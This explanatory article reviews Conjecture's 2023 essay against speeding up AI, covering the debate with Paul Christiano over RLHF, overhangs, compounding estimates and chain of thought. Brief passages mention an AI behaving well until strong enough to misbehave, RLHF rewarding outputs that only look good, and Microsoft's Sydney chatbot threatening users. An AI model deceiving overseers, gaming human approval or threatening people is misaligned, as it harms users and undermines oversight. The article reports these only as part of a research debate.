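# Conjecture's 2023 post "Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve"

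## The post and the dispute it joined

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* is a short essay on whether people who work on AI safety may make AI more powerful in the course of making it safe. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published it on 15 February 2023 on its website and on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. Conjecture argues that anyone who puts the risk of a catastrophe from "unaligned AGI" above 10% should consider it "obviously bad" to make public progress towards AGI go faster. It accepts that some circumstances may require doing so, but says they would have to be more extreme, and the evidence much better, than people in the field commonly assume.

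AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and an unaligned AGI would pursue something else. Researchers distinguish alignment from capabilities, which are what a system can do, whether or not it does what people want. For example, being able to write a working computer program is a capability, while writing the program the user had in mind, without a shortcut the user would object to, is a matter of alignment. Much of the dispute arises because the two are hard to separate in practice. A technique that gets a model to follow instructions also makes it more useful, and more useful models attract money.

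The authors defend the default because they think researchers must solve alignment before somebody deploys the first "lethal" AGI. Faster progress brings that deployment closer, and nothing guarantees that alignment research will speed up to match. The 10% figure only identifies the readers who ought to accept the conclusion and isn't used in any calculation. The word "public" matters because a discovery that stays inside one group doesn't advance the rest of the field, and the authors count slow spread as a benefit. Conjecture's policy on infohazards, meaning information whose spread could do harm, explained that containing such information means keeping it from everyone, including people who could never use it.

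The conclusion does not strictly follow from the 10% alone. A LessWrong commenter asked about someone who thinks a world without AGI is even more likely to end badly, given nuclear proliferation and the growing ease of making bioweapons. That person could accept the premise and still want AGI sooner. The default therefore also assumes that the extra time for alignment does more good than the delay does harm. Most people in the discussion seem to have shared this assumption. Paul Christiano, the researcher whose views the essay chiefly criticises, commented that accelerating AI progress is generally bad and that people concerned with existential safety should want slower and smoother deployment. The authors replied that they fully agreed. The remaining dispute was over how much harm a given piece of work does and what could justify it.

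### The authors and their moment

LessWrong credits the post to Andrea Miotti and an account called "remember", while the copy on Conjecture's site names only the company. Miotti later founded ControlAI, a campaigning organisation. It is unclear who "remember" was. It was probably not Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Conjecture who signed other posts with Miotti, because LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* (2022) lists "remember" and Alfour as co-authors of a different post.

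Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Alfour founded the company in March 2022, according to Conjecture's *Our Story*. It grew out of EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that Leahy and Black had co-founded in 2020 to build and openly release large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next). Two of EleutherAI's models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, were the largest open-source releases of their time. So the company that asked others not to accelerate AI came from a group that had released powerful models to the public, and it went on to build models of its own. The EA Forum describes Conjecture as a for-profit organisation with venture funding from investors including Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried. This history doesn't refute the essay, but it does mean that Conjecture was itself exposed to the commercial pressure it was writing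 about.

The dispute was heated partly because of its timing. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eleven weeks before the post, and the public response had startled even people who followed the field. In the first week of February, members of LessWrong were discussing Google's $300 million investment in Anthropic, a rival AI company, and on 7 February they discussed Microsoft's plan to build a new OpenAI model into its search engine. To people who feared AGI, this looked like the start of a race, and many of them asked how much safety research had helped to start it. Suspicion fell on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers at OpenAI had developed and the company had used to turn a text predictor into a conversational assistant.

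Christiano was one of those researchers. In late January 2023 he published a defence, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, from which the Conjecture essay took its main quotations. The two sides already knew each other's views. Conjecture had arranged a Slack exchange between Christiano and Alfour on 11 December 2022, and Miotti and others published the transcript nine days after the essay.

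### How RLHF works

After its initial training, a language model is good at continuing text but not at being helpful. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. RLHF changes this in stages. First, the developers have the model write two or more outputs for the same prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. Comparisons work better than grades because people who would disagree on a mark out of ten will often agree on which of two answers is better.

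Next, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It gives each output a score, and training adjusts the scores to fit the comparisons. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the score of A minus the score of B. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%.

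The next stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce more of the kind of answer that scores well. The reward model is used because people could never rate the number of outputs this stage needs. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the language model tends to end up producing strange outputs that the reward model overrates.

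Imitation learning, also called supervised fine-tuning, is simpler than RLHF. People write or select good answers and the model learns to reproduce them, without a reward model or any scoring of its own attempts. Because RLHF does score the model's attempts, the model can learn from poor answers as well as good ones. It can also come to do better than the people who would have written the examples, wherever judging an answer is easier than producing it. This reliance on human judgment is also a weakness, because RLHF rewards what people approve of and, as Christiano concedes, some outputs look fine but are actually bad. Estimates of RLHF's effect on AI progress depend partly on how much it adds to imitation learning in practice.

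### Why Christiano built it

Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 for reasons that go back to a view he already held in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train it towards the highly rated actions. Other researchers hoped to write human values as a formal function, or to define properties such as having a low impact on the world. Christiano expected his own approach to run into trouble too, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it was strong enough to misbehave, then act too quickly for anyone to correct it.

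One remedy he had in mind was iterated amplification, in which people use AI helpers to judge work that they could not judge alone, and then train the next system on the result. Another was adversarial training, in which developers search for situations where a model misbehaves and train the misbehaviour away. Before 2017, however, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought the whole idea impractical because human evaluations cost too much. They had no interest in the deeper difficulties of a method that they did not expect to work at all. Since all his more elaborate proposals also depended on costly feedback, he set out to show that the basic version was feasible.

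At OpenAI, Christiano first considered using synthetic feedback generated by an algorithm, but his manager Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him to go straight to human judgements. That project went better than expected. A prototype with language models in mid-2017 did not look good enough to scale up, and Christiano's timetable for language models proved too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half. Geoffrey Irving, a colleague, started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, and after a follow-up paper the method seemed ready for commercial use. Ryan Lowe led its application in OpenAI's products. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

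Christiano argues that the benefits of this work are mostly indirect. He reasons that it is hard to persuade people to work on an advanced alignment problem by arguing that RLHF would not solve it when nobody has built RLHF or seen it fail. Once the method exists, researchers can test their predictions about where it fails. They can also turn to its actual shortcomings, which, in his account, much earlier alignment research neglected in favour of problems that matter only if learning from human feedback requires an impossible amount of feedback. Two further proposals build directly on RLHF. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and in recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate the next system. Christiano thinks both are plausible for systems somewhat beyond human ability.

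Christiano's last reason is practical experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work. Christiano replies that some of these plans are not much more complex than RLHF in which AI helps the human raters, and that people implement complex things by taking small steps and correcting them. He argues that a safety community that avoided everything useful to industry would never learn to do this. But he also says that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment work, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

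Much of this case depends on whether learning from human judgement is ultimately a workable approach, as Christiano acknowledges. He answers four objections: that RLHF speeds up AI by making it profitable, that it hides problems researchers would otherwise have to fix, that it is less safe than imitation, and that the entire approach is impractical. He would find the last most damaging if it were true, because most of the benefits would then be illusory.

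### What the essay takes up

Miotti and the co-author quote only from Christiano's answer to the charge that RLHF speeds up AI, and do not discuss whether RLHF taught anyone anything about alignment. Even if they are right on every point about acceleration, they have not shown whether RLHF did more good than harm. They settle that question by placing the burden of proof on the other side.

The post begins with two arguments it calls "dangerous". The first is that work that pushes capabilities matters little if others would soon have done the same. This is a claim about counterfactual effect, the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. The post responds that research is less efficient than this argument assumes, so an idea obvious to one person may go unused for years, and that small early gains can have large effects later.

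The second argument concerns overhangs, which are gaps between what existing technology could do and what people have so far got it to do. The essay's example is chain of thought. A model that writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer often does better on hard problems, but for some time few people knew this. Those who want to close overhangs early fear that the gap will otherwise grow and then close all at once, leaving society no time to adjust. The authors answer that closing an overhang is indistinguishable from discovering a new capability. They then argue that the case for capabilities work "should be overwhelming", not merely convincing, because such work brings money and prestige and any one group can go ahead without the consent of the rest.

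The essay's target shifts more than this outline suggests. Its introduction is about deliberate acceleration, which means making AI more capable on purpose in the belief that this helps safety. But the passage it quotes from Christiano under the first argument is about incidental acceleration, where safety research speeds up progress as a side effect. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, made a related complaint in the comments. He pointed out that the first argument is only that a harm is small, and that nobody could use it to recommend pure capabilities work. A footnote in the essay also quotes Shah on the danger that actively slowing AI down would increase overhangs, which is a reason not to slow progress but doesn't justify speeding it up.

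The post does not blame any specific lab. It mentions ChatGPT and the GPT models as milestones and describes "labs" in general as taking up chain of thought. In a footnote, the authors call it "extremely laudable" that Christiano and Shah set out their positions in public, and explain that they chose Christiano's post because its arguments were concrete, not to single him out. Shah took the essay to be addressed to full-time alignment researchers. The authors said they also meant it for the many other people whose decisions affect AI. Shah replied that such people were unlikely to put the chance of catastrophe above 10% in the first place.

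OpenAI and Anthropic come up only in the comments, where Christiano weighed the two companies' plans. He thought that deliberately advancing AI for the sake of safety mattered far more than the side effects of safety research. The authors replied that side effects did worry them, which was why Conjecture had an infohazard policy, but that deliberate acceleration worried them most. They had in mind the argument that systems closer to being dangerous should be built sooner because they are more fruitful to study. They credited OpenAI for publishing its approach to alignment, and asked it for a more detailed and concrete account of the altruistic justification for speeding up AI development.

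## Whether work that others would soon have done still speeds AI up

A researcher whose safety work also makes AI more capable can defend it by saying that someone else would soon have done it. If a rival would have published the same method in June, publishing it in May brings it forward by only a month. Christiano's defence of RLHF relies partly on this argument. He wrote that the more commercially important the method became, the more certain it was that other people would develop it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* makes a third point, after those about inefficient research and small early gains, which is that small accelerations soon add up if every alignment researcher excuses their own.

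### Whether somebody else would have done it

The authors argue that markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard to make them so. Few machine learning researchers work at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so a good idea could go unused. The authors accept that someone might eventually have come up with RLHF, because it was easy to find, but they don't think this is true of ideas in general.

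John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, has made remarks that support them. He thinks that, with full hindsight, a few people could have built something at the level of GPT-3.5, the model underneath ChatGPT, in 2018 or 2019, as quoted in TeamDay's *John Schulman*. If he is right, a very popular product could have been built about three years before anybody made it. But hindsight makes such things look easier than they were, and his remark covers the whole process, including training the underlying model, not just RLHF. Google had its own chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, but Schulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that these were more for fun, with the model pretending to be some character, and that they could not have helped him rewrite his code.

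The evidence about RLHF itself is more mixed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that no capabilities-focused lab except Anthropic had set up its own RLHF system, and many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI. He also recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano used to doubt RLHF would have such a large commercial effect, because if it did, capabilities researchers would already have been working on it. If Habryka remembers correctly, ChatGPT's success is evidence against the kind of reasoning the essay criticises.

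Christiano replied that he had always expected other people to do RLHF once it mattered commercially. He named Schulman as a likely candidate because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3. Schulman's own account confirms the move. Habryka found the example unconvincing because he believed that Schulman also cared about safety and would have dropped the work if somebody had argued forcefully that it would help commercialise AI. Habryka would have given more weight to RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano.

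The argument also reduces the benefits that can be credited to the work, because if others would soon have developed RLHF, they would soon have supplied its benefits for alignment too. Christiano accepts that he only brought the method forward, and says this was valuable because researchers could start on the next problem sooner. The objection he finds most compelling is that they mostly couldn't, because most of the work meant to follow RLHF did not go well on models of GPT-3's generation. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Alignment researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied approaches that worked at small scale.

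### What compounding does to an early gain

The essay illustrates its claim about early gains with a hypothetical graph of AI capabilities over time. Two exponential curves rise towards the point when someone deploys the first "lethal" AGI. One gets a small early boost and reaches that point much sooner than the other. According to the caption on Conjecture's copy, the large later effect is "due to exponential growth".

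Shah objected that the boost in the graph amounts to between a third and a half of all the time left before catastrophe, so one piece of research would have to achieve what everyone else combined achieves in that time. He thought a boost that large would take something like a new training method that gave GPT-3's performance for GPT-2's computing power. Another commenter read the graph the same way, and argued that a jump that gets the world to AGI in ten years instead of fifteen is worth five years of progress, even if it looks small at the left-hand end of the curve.

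The mathematics is on Shah's side. Let C be the level of capabilities, and suppose that it grows in proportion to itself, so that dC/dt = kC. The time needed to reach a threshold C\* is then ln(C\*/C)/k. If a discovery raises C by a fraction f, the threshold comes forward by

ln(1 + f) / k.

This expression doesn't depend on the date of the discovery or the distance to the threshold. If capabilities double every year, k is about 0.69, and a 5% jump saves about 26 days, whether it comes ten years before AGI or two. At this pace, a researcher would have to multiply capabilities by 32 to save five years. The absolute gap between the two curves keeps widening, which is probably why the graph is persuasive, but AGI still arrives only about 26 days earlier.

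Miotti replied that the graph was only an "intuition pump", a quick version of something he had drawn on a whiteboard to remind people that effects compound. He wrote that adding more equations would not be a good use of the authors' time, since nobody has a detailed enough model of progress. Instead, he gave the example of a discovery that brings $2 billion of extra investment into AI now. If that money compounds at 20% a year, he argued, it will have added far more than $2 billion after ten years. The sum would be about $12.4 billion. Shah asked why anyone should measure the effect in dollars, and why the discovery should be worth the same amount now as later. He was right to question the example, because it leaves out the growth of the rest of the field. If the field starts with $100 billion and also grows by 20% a year, it will have about $619 billion after ten years. The extra money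 is 2% of the field's total at both dates, which puts the field about 40 days ahead each time.

Early jumps have different effects under other growth laws. A commenter who had worked at OpenAI agreed with Shah about the exponential but suggested that the post's claim might hold if growth were hyperbolic, meaning that it speeds up so fast that it reaches infinity at a finite date. The simplest case is dC/dt = kC², where the time remaining until that date is T = 1/(kC). A jump by a fraction f reduces this to T/(1 + f), so a 5% jump brings the date forward by about 5.7 months when ten years remain, but only 35 days when two years remain. This is also an illustration, and nobody in the discussion claimed that AI progress follows such a law. Shah complained that the commenter was looking for new support for a claim whose original argument had failed, and the commenter accepted that the post's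 model was roughly "zero evidence" for the claim.

Shah proposed estimating the damage by asking how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same advance, and this method works even in the hyperbolic case. Whenever the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capabilities, a jump puts the field where it would have been some time later, and everything afterwards happens earlier by that amount. Under the hyperbolic law, the early jump saves 5.7 months because the field, still moving slowly, would have needed that long to gain the same 5%. The method also works for the S-curve described in the post's text. Compounding therefore adds nothing to the estimate, although it may mean that a given percentage gain saves more time at one stage than another.

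The authors have a better argument if a discovery changes the growth rate itself. They wrote in the comments that impressive models bring attention and investment into the field, and that the earlier this money arrives, the sooner its larger effects follow. Suppose a product attracts enough money and talent to raise the growth rate k by 1% permanently. With ten years left at the old pace, this shortens the wait by about 36 days, and with two years left, by about seven. Early work is more dangerous in this case, and Shah's objection to the graph doesn't apply. However, the effect depends on how much money and talent the work attracts and how long they stay, neither of which can be read from an exponential curve.

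A jump might also leave the date unchanged. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technological progress, described a model in which an underlying trend depends only on time and each new system falls somewhere around it. An early success is then good luck and predicts nothing about later years. In a second model, there is no such trend, advances arrive at random, and a large one permanently shortens the wait. The group's preliminary look at data on AI and other technologies suggested that a large advance does not affect the later rate of progress, which favours the second model and gives the post's argument some support. However, the dataset was small, and the researcher had done no rigorous statistics.

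### Estimates for RLHF and ChatGPT

In a footnote added long after his post, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He called both figures wild guesses. By these estimates, he would be among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI in that period, though not in the top ten, and he conceded that this is in some sense a big acceleration. He still did not consider it a major downside, because so little was happening in an average week of 2018 that would reduce the risk from AI.

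Habryka's best guess was that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of this effect to RLHF, because he saw it as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano thought the figure was unreasonable. He argued that if every influential event were given that much credit, the total would be vastly more than the investment those events were supposed to explain.

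Habryka then put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, supposed that about half of this could vary from year to year, and attributed half of the variation to the success of products. Product success would therefore account for $50–125 billion of the variation, of which $10 billion is 8–20%. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly, and was now happy to accept an increase of 2–5%. He also corrected his earlier objection in Habryka's favour, noting that the variances of independent influences add up, so a hundred influences worth $10 billion each would produce a typical swing of only $100 billion.

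Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much sooner AGI would arrive. Christiano estimated that a 2–5% rise in investment would bring it forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. He guessed that the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment, so each dollar sped AGI up three to five times as much. He also gave some weight to the chance that the release had made the race much worse, and he worried about the number of companies taking part, which a figure in weeks doesn't capture well. A third commenter thought the investment total was inflated and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies. A smaller total would make $10 billion a larger share of it, so this correction does not clearly favour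 Christiano.

All these figures are for the release of ChatGPT. If RLHF deserves at least half the credit, as Habryka believes, it would account for at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it by imitation on good dialogues. He thinks it succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could use, and because the public had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. How much RLHF is to blame therefore depends largely on how much it added to imitation learning.

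Two OpenAI models from 2022 offer a partial test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF, and Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. Users disagreed about the progress. One had gotten poor results from small Turing tests on the earlier model and found ChatGPT much better at dialogue on the day it came out. Another, who had worked with OpenAI's models on most days for a year, saw a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less clear one after that. The comparison between the two models is also imperfect. OpenAI may have trained them on different data, and the examples that text-davinci-002 imitated included model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. Because that model had already learned from human feedback, the test shows at most what the reward model and reinforcement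 learning added.

A second piece of evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which began to insult and threaten users in February 2023. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. Habryka concluded that Sydney had been trained with the next best alternative to RLHF, and that this difference made the product unviable. Christiano answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and the LaMDA of early 2022 did not, even though neither had gone through RLHF. Habryka admitted that poor data was a plausible explanation but offered to bet that more imitation training alone would leave Sydney with much worse failures than ChatGPT's. Another commenter suggested an explanation that fits both sets of evidence. RLHF may do little to improve good answers but much more to prevent bad ones,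 which matter a lot to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. If so, Christiano's comparisons would understate RLHF's commercial value.

Schulman's later account is the most informative, because he knew how OpenAI had built the product. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked him whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public tools for adapting its models. Schulman answered that with access to GPT-3.5 they could have come "decently close", but not by training once on answers that people had written, because it is hard to make a model fit human writing exactly, even when the writing is very good. They would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs and the model was trained on the corrections, which he said looks a bit more like reinforcement learning. He said this would have come pretty close to ChatGPT but would have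 been "non-trivial". Christiano was therefore roughly right that OpenAI could have managed without RLHF, and Habryka was right that the alternative would have been harder work than it sounds.

The same interview supports Christiano on two other points. Schulman said that people labelling data had a much clearer idea of what a helpful chat assistant should do than of what it meant to complete a text helpfully, and the model behaved more sensibly as a result. So the conversational format improved the product as well as making it popular. He also said that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The public would probably have been surprised within months anyway, as Christiano had argued. In October 2023, Patel asked Christiano on the Dwarkesh Podcast about the billions that had followed ChatGPT. Christiano said that ChatGPT's publicity had probably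 done more harm than good, but much less harm than speeding up AI as a whole.

### Adding the accelerations up

One researcher's work may be worth speeding AI up by a few days, but many researchers could each make the same excuse. The essay calls this "dangerous decision theory". Suppose that two safety teams are about to publish the same method and that nobody else would find it for a year. Each team can truthfully say that its silence would delay the method by only a week or so, because the other team would still publish. But if both kept quiet, they would delay it by a year. The excuse is therefore weakest when the "others" are also safety researchers who would listen to the same appeal, which is what Habryka suspected of Schulman.

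One way to deal with this is to estimate the effect of all safety researchers at once. A comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, probably by Christiano, does so by multiplying three numbers. The first is the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety, which the commenter puts at 1% or 10% depending on the definition. The second is how much these researchers speed up capabilities, as a fraction of how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly, which the commenter guesses is 10%. The third is the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month, which the commenter guesses is ten.

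Take the case in which safety researchers make up 10% of the field. In a year they do a year's worth of safety research, and they also advance capabilities by 10% of 10% of a year, or nearly four days. Each of those days does ten times as much harm as a day of safety research does good, so the total harm cancels about 36 days of the year's safety work, or 10% of it. If safety researchers are 1% of the field, the cost is 1%. The commenter thought that the main disagreement was over the second number. Many people worried about AI safety seemed to put it nearer 100%, and some at ten times for what they considered good alignment work. The result changes in proportion:

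| Speed-up compared with direct capabilities work | Cost if safety researchers are 1% of the field | Cost if they are 10% of the field |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% of the value of safety work | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

The commenter wrote that side effects become worth thinking about at 100% and a major consideration in choosing projects at 1,000%. The table supports a stronger statement about 1,000%, which is that safety research would at best break even, and with the larger share of researchers it would do ten times as much harm as good.

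The commenter's own final figure was about 1%. Faster chips, experience with products and the training of new staff also bring AGI closer, and the commenter put research's share below 30%, which reduces every entry in the table by at least two thirds. Avoiding the riskier topics also has a downside. The commenter guessed that giving up 30% of possible safety topics would do two to four times as much damage as shrinking all safety work by 30%, because the remaining topics would become crowded.

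The factor of ten for the harm of a lost month is as uncertain as the rest. It implies that safety research makes up about a tenth of everything useful that people are doing to prepare for AI. Christiano explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that alignment research can be a net loss if it speeds AI up, because a delay also gives governments and other institutions time to prepare. The more they are doing, the more harm each lost month does. If a delay were good only because it left more time for alignment research, doing that research could never be a net loss. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, has a different reason to think lost time is harmful. He believes that alignment insights have to come one after another, while many people can advance capabilities in parallel. The commenter disagreed and said that Soares had offered no real evidence for this.

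Some critics would reject the calculation because they don't believe the safety research makes anyone safer. The commenter thought they should say so openly, since the work would then be a waste even if it had no side effects. Another weakness of the model is that it describes safety researchers on average, and RLHF was not an average project. Christiano guessed that he was responsible for a few tenths of a percent of all AI progress over several years, which is well above an equal share in any field of more than a few hundred people. Part of that came from helping to train language models, which he considers a more serious charge against safety researchers than RLHF. Even so, the average can be low while a few projects cause most of the acceleration, so researchers who suspect their own project is one of these should be little reassured by the 1%.

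## Whether speeding AI up on purpose can make it safer

Christiano's estimates treat faster AI progress as a downside of safety research. But some people who fear a catastrophe think that some kinds of acceleration do more good than harm. They argue that progress now can prevent a sudden jump later, or that developers who worry about safety need to build the most capable systems themselves.

### Closing an overhang early

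In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang. People would have underestimated AI for longer, so change would have been slower at first but more abrupt once they noticed. He also argued that companies that hold back spending now will scale up faster later, from a lower starting point. He would rather that training the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion than $1 billion, presumably because a company that has already spent $10 billion can't easily spend ten times as much. He expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of a delay. He also disliked slowing AI down by keeping it from doing what people want, which he compared to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes would hurt more and the public would resist new ones.

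Conjecture replies that closing an overhang also means discovering a capability. As Shah pointed out, Christiano would accept this. Christiano's point was that discovering a capability has a benefit as well as a cost, so showing that the cost exists doesn't refute him. Conjecture also argues that no theory predicts which capabilities are safe with which model. It compares each advance to the roll of a die that becomes more heavily loaded as AI improves, so a technique that was harmless with GPT-3 might be dangerous with GPT-4. But if somebody is going to find the technique anyway, this increasing danger is also a reason to find it while the models are weak.

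The commenter who had worked at OpenAI named two conditions under which closing an overhang would be clearly good. It must be almost certain that somebody will close it eventually, and closing it early must have no effect on progress beyond that point. The second condition fails if impressive demonstrations attract more spending, if people get new ideas from working longer with better models, or if closing the overhang is all that remains to reach AGI. As a case that meets both conditions, the commenter imagined that AGI is exactly X years away and that pressing a button delivers X/2 years of research at once, followed by X/2 years with no research. AGI then arrives on the original date, and everyone has had X/2 years to study better systems. The commenter first concluded that people who are unsure whether the conditions hold should leave the overhang alone. Shah objected that this would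 rule out anything with a downside, however large its benefits. The commenter then made the weaker claim that the benefit is usually much smaller than the harm from losing time.

A hardware overhang would build up if AI research stopped while chips kept improving. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) gives the example of a five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities, after which developers could immediately train on far more computing power than before. The group looked for such overhangs in other technologies and found none. Developers might not catch up at once, according to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, because they learn from each training run, so a run of 10^28 operations goes better if they did one of 10^27 a year earlier. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* cites the shortage of AI chips as strong evidence against a sharp jump after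 a pause, but acknowledges that holding back one input while the others kept growing could still cause one.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the hardware argument in February 2023 to defend building AGI soon. He wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", where takeoff is the passage from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. He reasoned that with less spare computing power available, takeoff would be slower and leave more time to solve safety problems by experiment. One LessWrong reader was puzzled, because if AGI came very soon, developers could still greatly increase their use of chips. Another thought Altman was comparing early AGI with a ten-year halt, after which AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The argument makes sense on that reading, but it isn't a reason to make more chips, and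 a third reader asked why someone worried about an overhang of computing power was raising money for chip manufacturing. In 2025, OpenAI signed computing deals worth more than a trillion dollars.

*In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a direct reply to Conjecture, defends acceleration when it makes society adapt enough to be worth the risk. Its main example is Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator that made people take faked pictures more seriously and, in the author's view, added little to the danger from AGI. The author also wanted OpenAI to release models without safety features so the public could see that powerful AI can be evil. A commenter replied that this approach would be ideal if people knew the level at which AI gets out of control and could all stop just short of it. But nobody knows that level, and the commenter doubted that people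 could coordinate well enough to stop there.

### Losing a year and regaining half

Christiano estimated this tradeoff in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. Suppose a discovery makes AI look a year more advanced than it otherwise would. He found it plausible that AGI would then arrive only half a year sooner, because progress also depends on investment, faster chips, newly trained researchers and people building products. AI that looks more advanced speeds these up, but by less than a year. The world therefore has a year less with weak systems and half a year more with stronger ones. If time with stronger systems is worth twice as much for safety, the gain and the loss cancel.

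If the world loses one year and later regains a fraction r of it, it breaks even when a later year is worth 1/r times as much as a present one. Regaining three months requires a ratio of four, and regaining nine months a ratio of only about 1.3. Christiano thought that most of the safety community's current work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe. If a ratio of ten applied to everything people do to prepare, half a year regained would make up for five years lost, and deliberate acceleration would look well worth it. He did not draw that conclusion because he thought the average ratio was lower.

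He concluded that acceleration had probably gone from good to bad around the time of GPT-3. If somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, he argued, AI might have reached its early-2023 abilities by 2018. Further progress would then have been slower, because researchers would already have used up the easy improvements and would be doing larger training runs. People would also have had more time to respond to the danger. By 2023 he thought faster progress was probably harmful, though less harmful than it appeared. He said he might well change his mind in retrospect if good safety work turned out to begin only once people had risky systems to study.

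"Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve" puts the turning point at GPT-2, about a year earlier, and for different reasons. Christiano assumes in his arithmetic that the field was heading for large language models anyway, so an early advance uses up progress that would have come later. The post suggests that researchers might instead have concentrated on symbolic programs, or on splitting problems among smaller networks, and it presents both as safer than one large general model. If GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew the field onto a more dangerous path, the lost time is not regained later.

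Even if the path was fixed, it is uncertain whether the half-year would be regained. The AI Impacts researcher's best guess was that Christiano was right that faster progress now means slower progress later, although large advances had not had this effect in the group's preliminary data. The researcher thought that the stock of possible advances is probably limited, which would support Christiano's claim because early discoveries would leave fewer for later. The group had not tested this idea because the progress in its data showed no sign of slowing down.

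### The case of chain of thought

In July 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3, noticed that the model failed at most simple arithmetic but could often get it right if they had a fictional character work through the problem one step at a time. According to "Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve", the trick took a few years to become widely known outside a small circle around the game. Companies then trained their models to reason this way, and could do much more with them. The post concludes that the trick's obscurity "drastically" slowed progress.

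Christiano disagreed with almost all of this. He doubted that AI Dungeon was the source, because writing out the steps is the obvious thing to try with a maths problem and people inside the labs had discussed it many times. He thought the technique became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, around the time of PaLM, a large model Google announced in 2022. He thought any delay would have almost no effect on when AGI arrives, and that whatever effect there was came from slower growth in investment. He also asked what large gain had come from training models to use chain of thought, which he said was not part of ChatGPT. The authors replied that several sources had told them the AI Dungeon story, including a Reddit comment by Gwern Branwen. They also cited PaLM as a model that had benefited.

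GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the trick openly, but it remained obscure. An early public example was the LessWrong post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*. Someone in the discussion wrote that finding the right prompts had been hard and that they had almost quit several times. Several groups, including EleutherAI, later rediscovered the trick. This supports the authors' claim that a good idea can be public but little used, but not the stronger claim that its obscurity held AI back by years.

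Reasoning models have since answered Christiano's question about the gain. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples to imitate, had raised one of its models' scores on the same exam from about 16% to 71%. Leading developers now routinely train their models this way. "Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve" was therefore right that chain of thought mattered a great deal.

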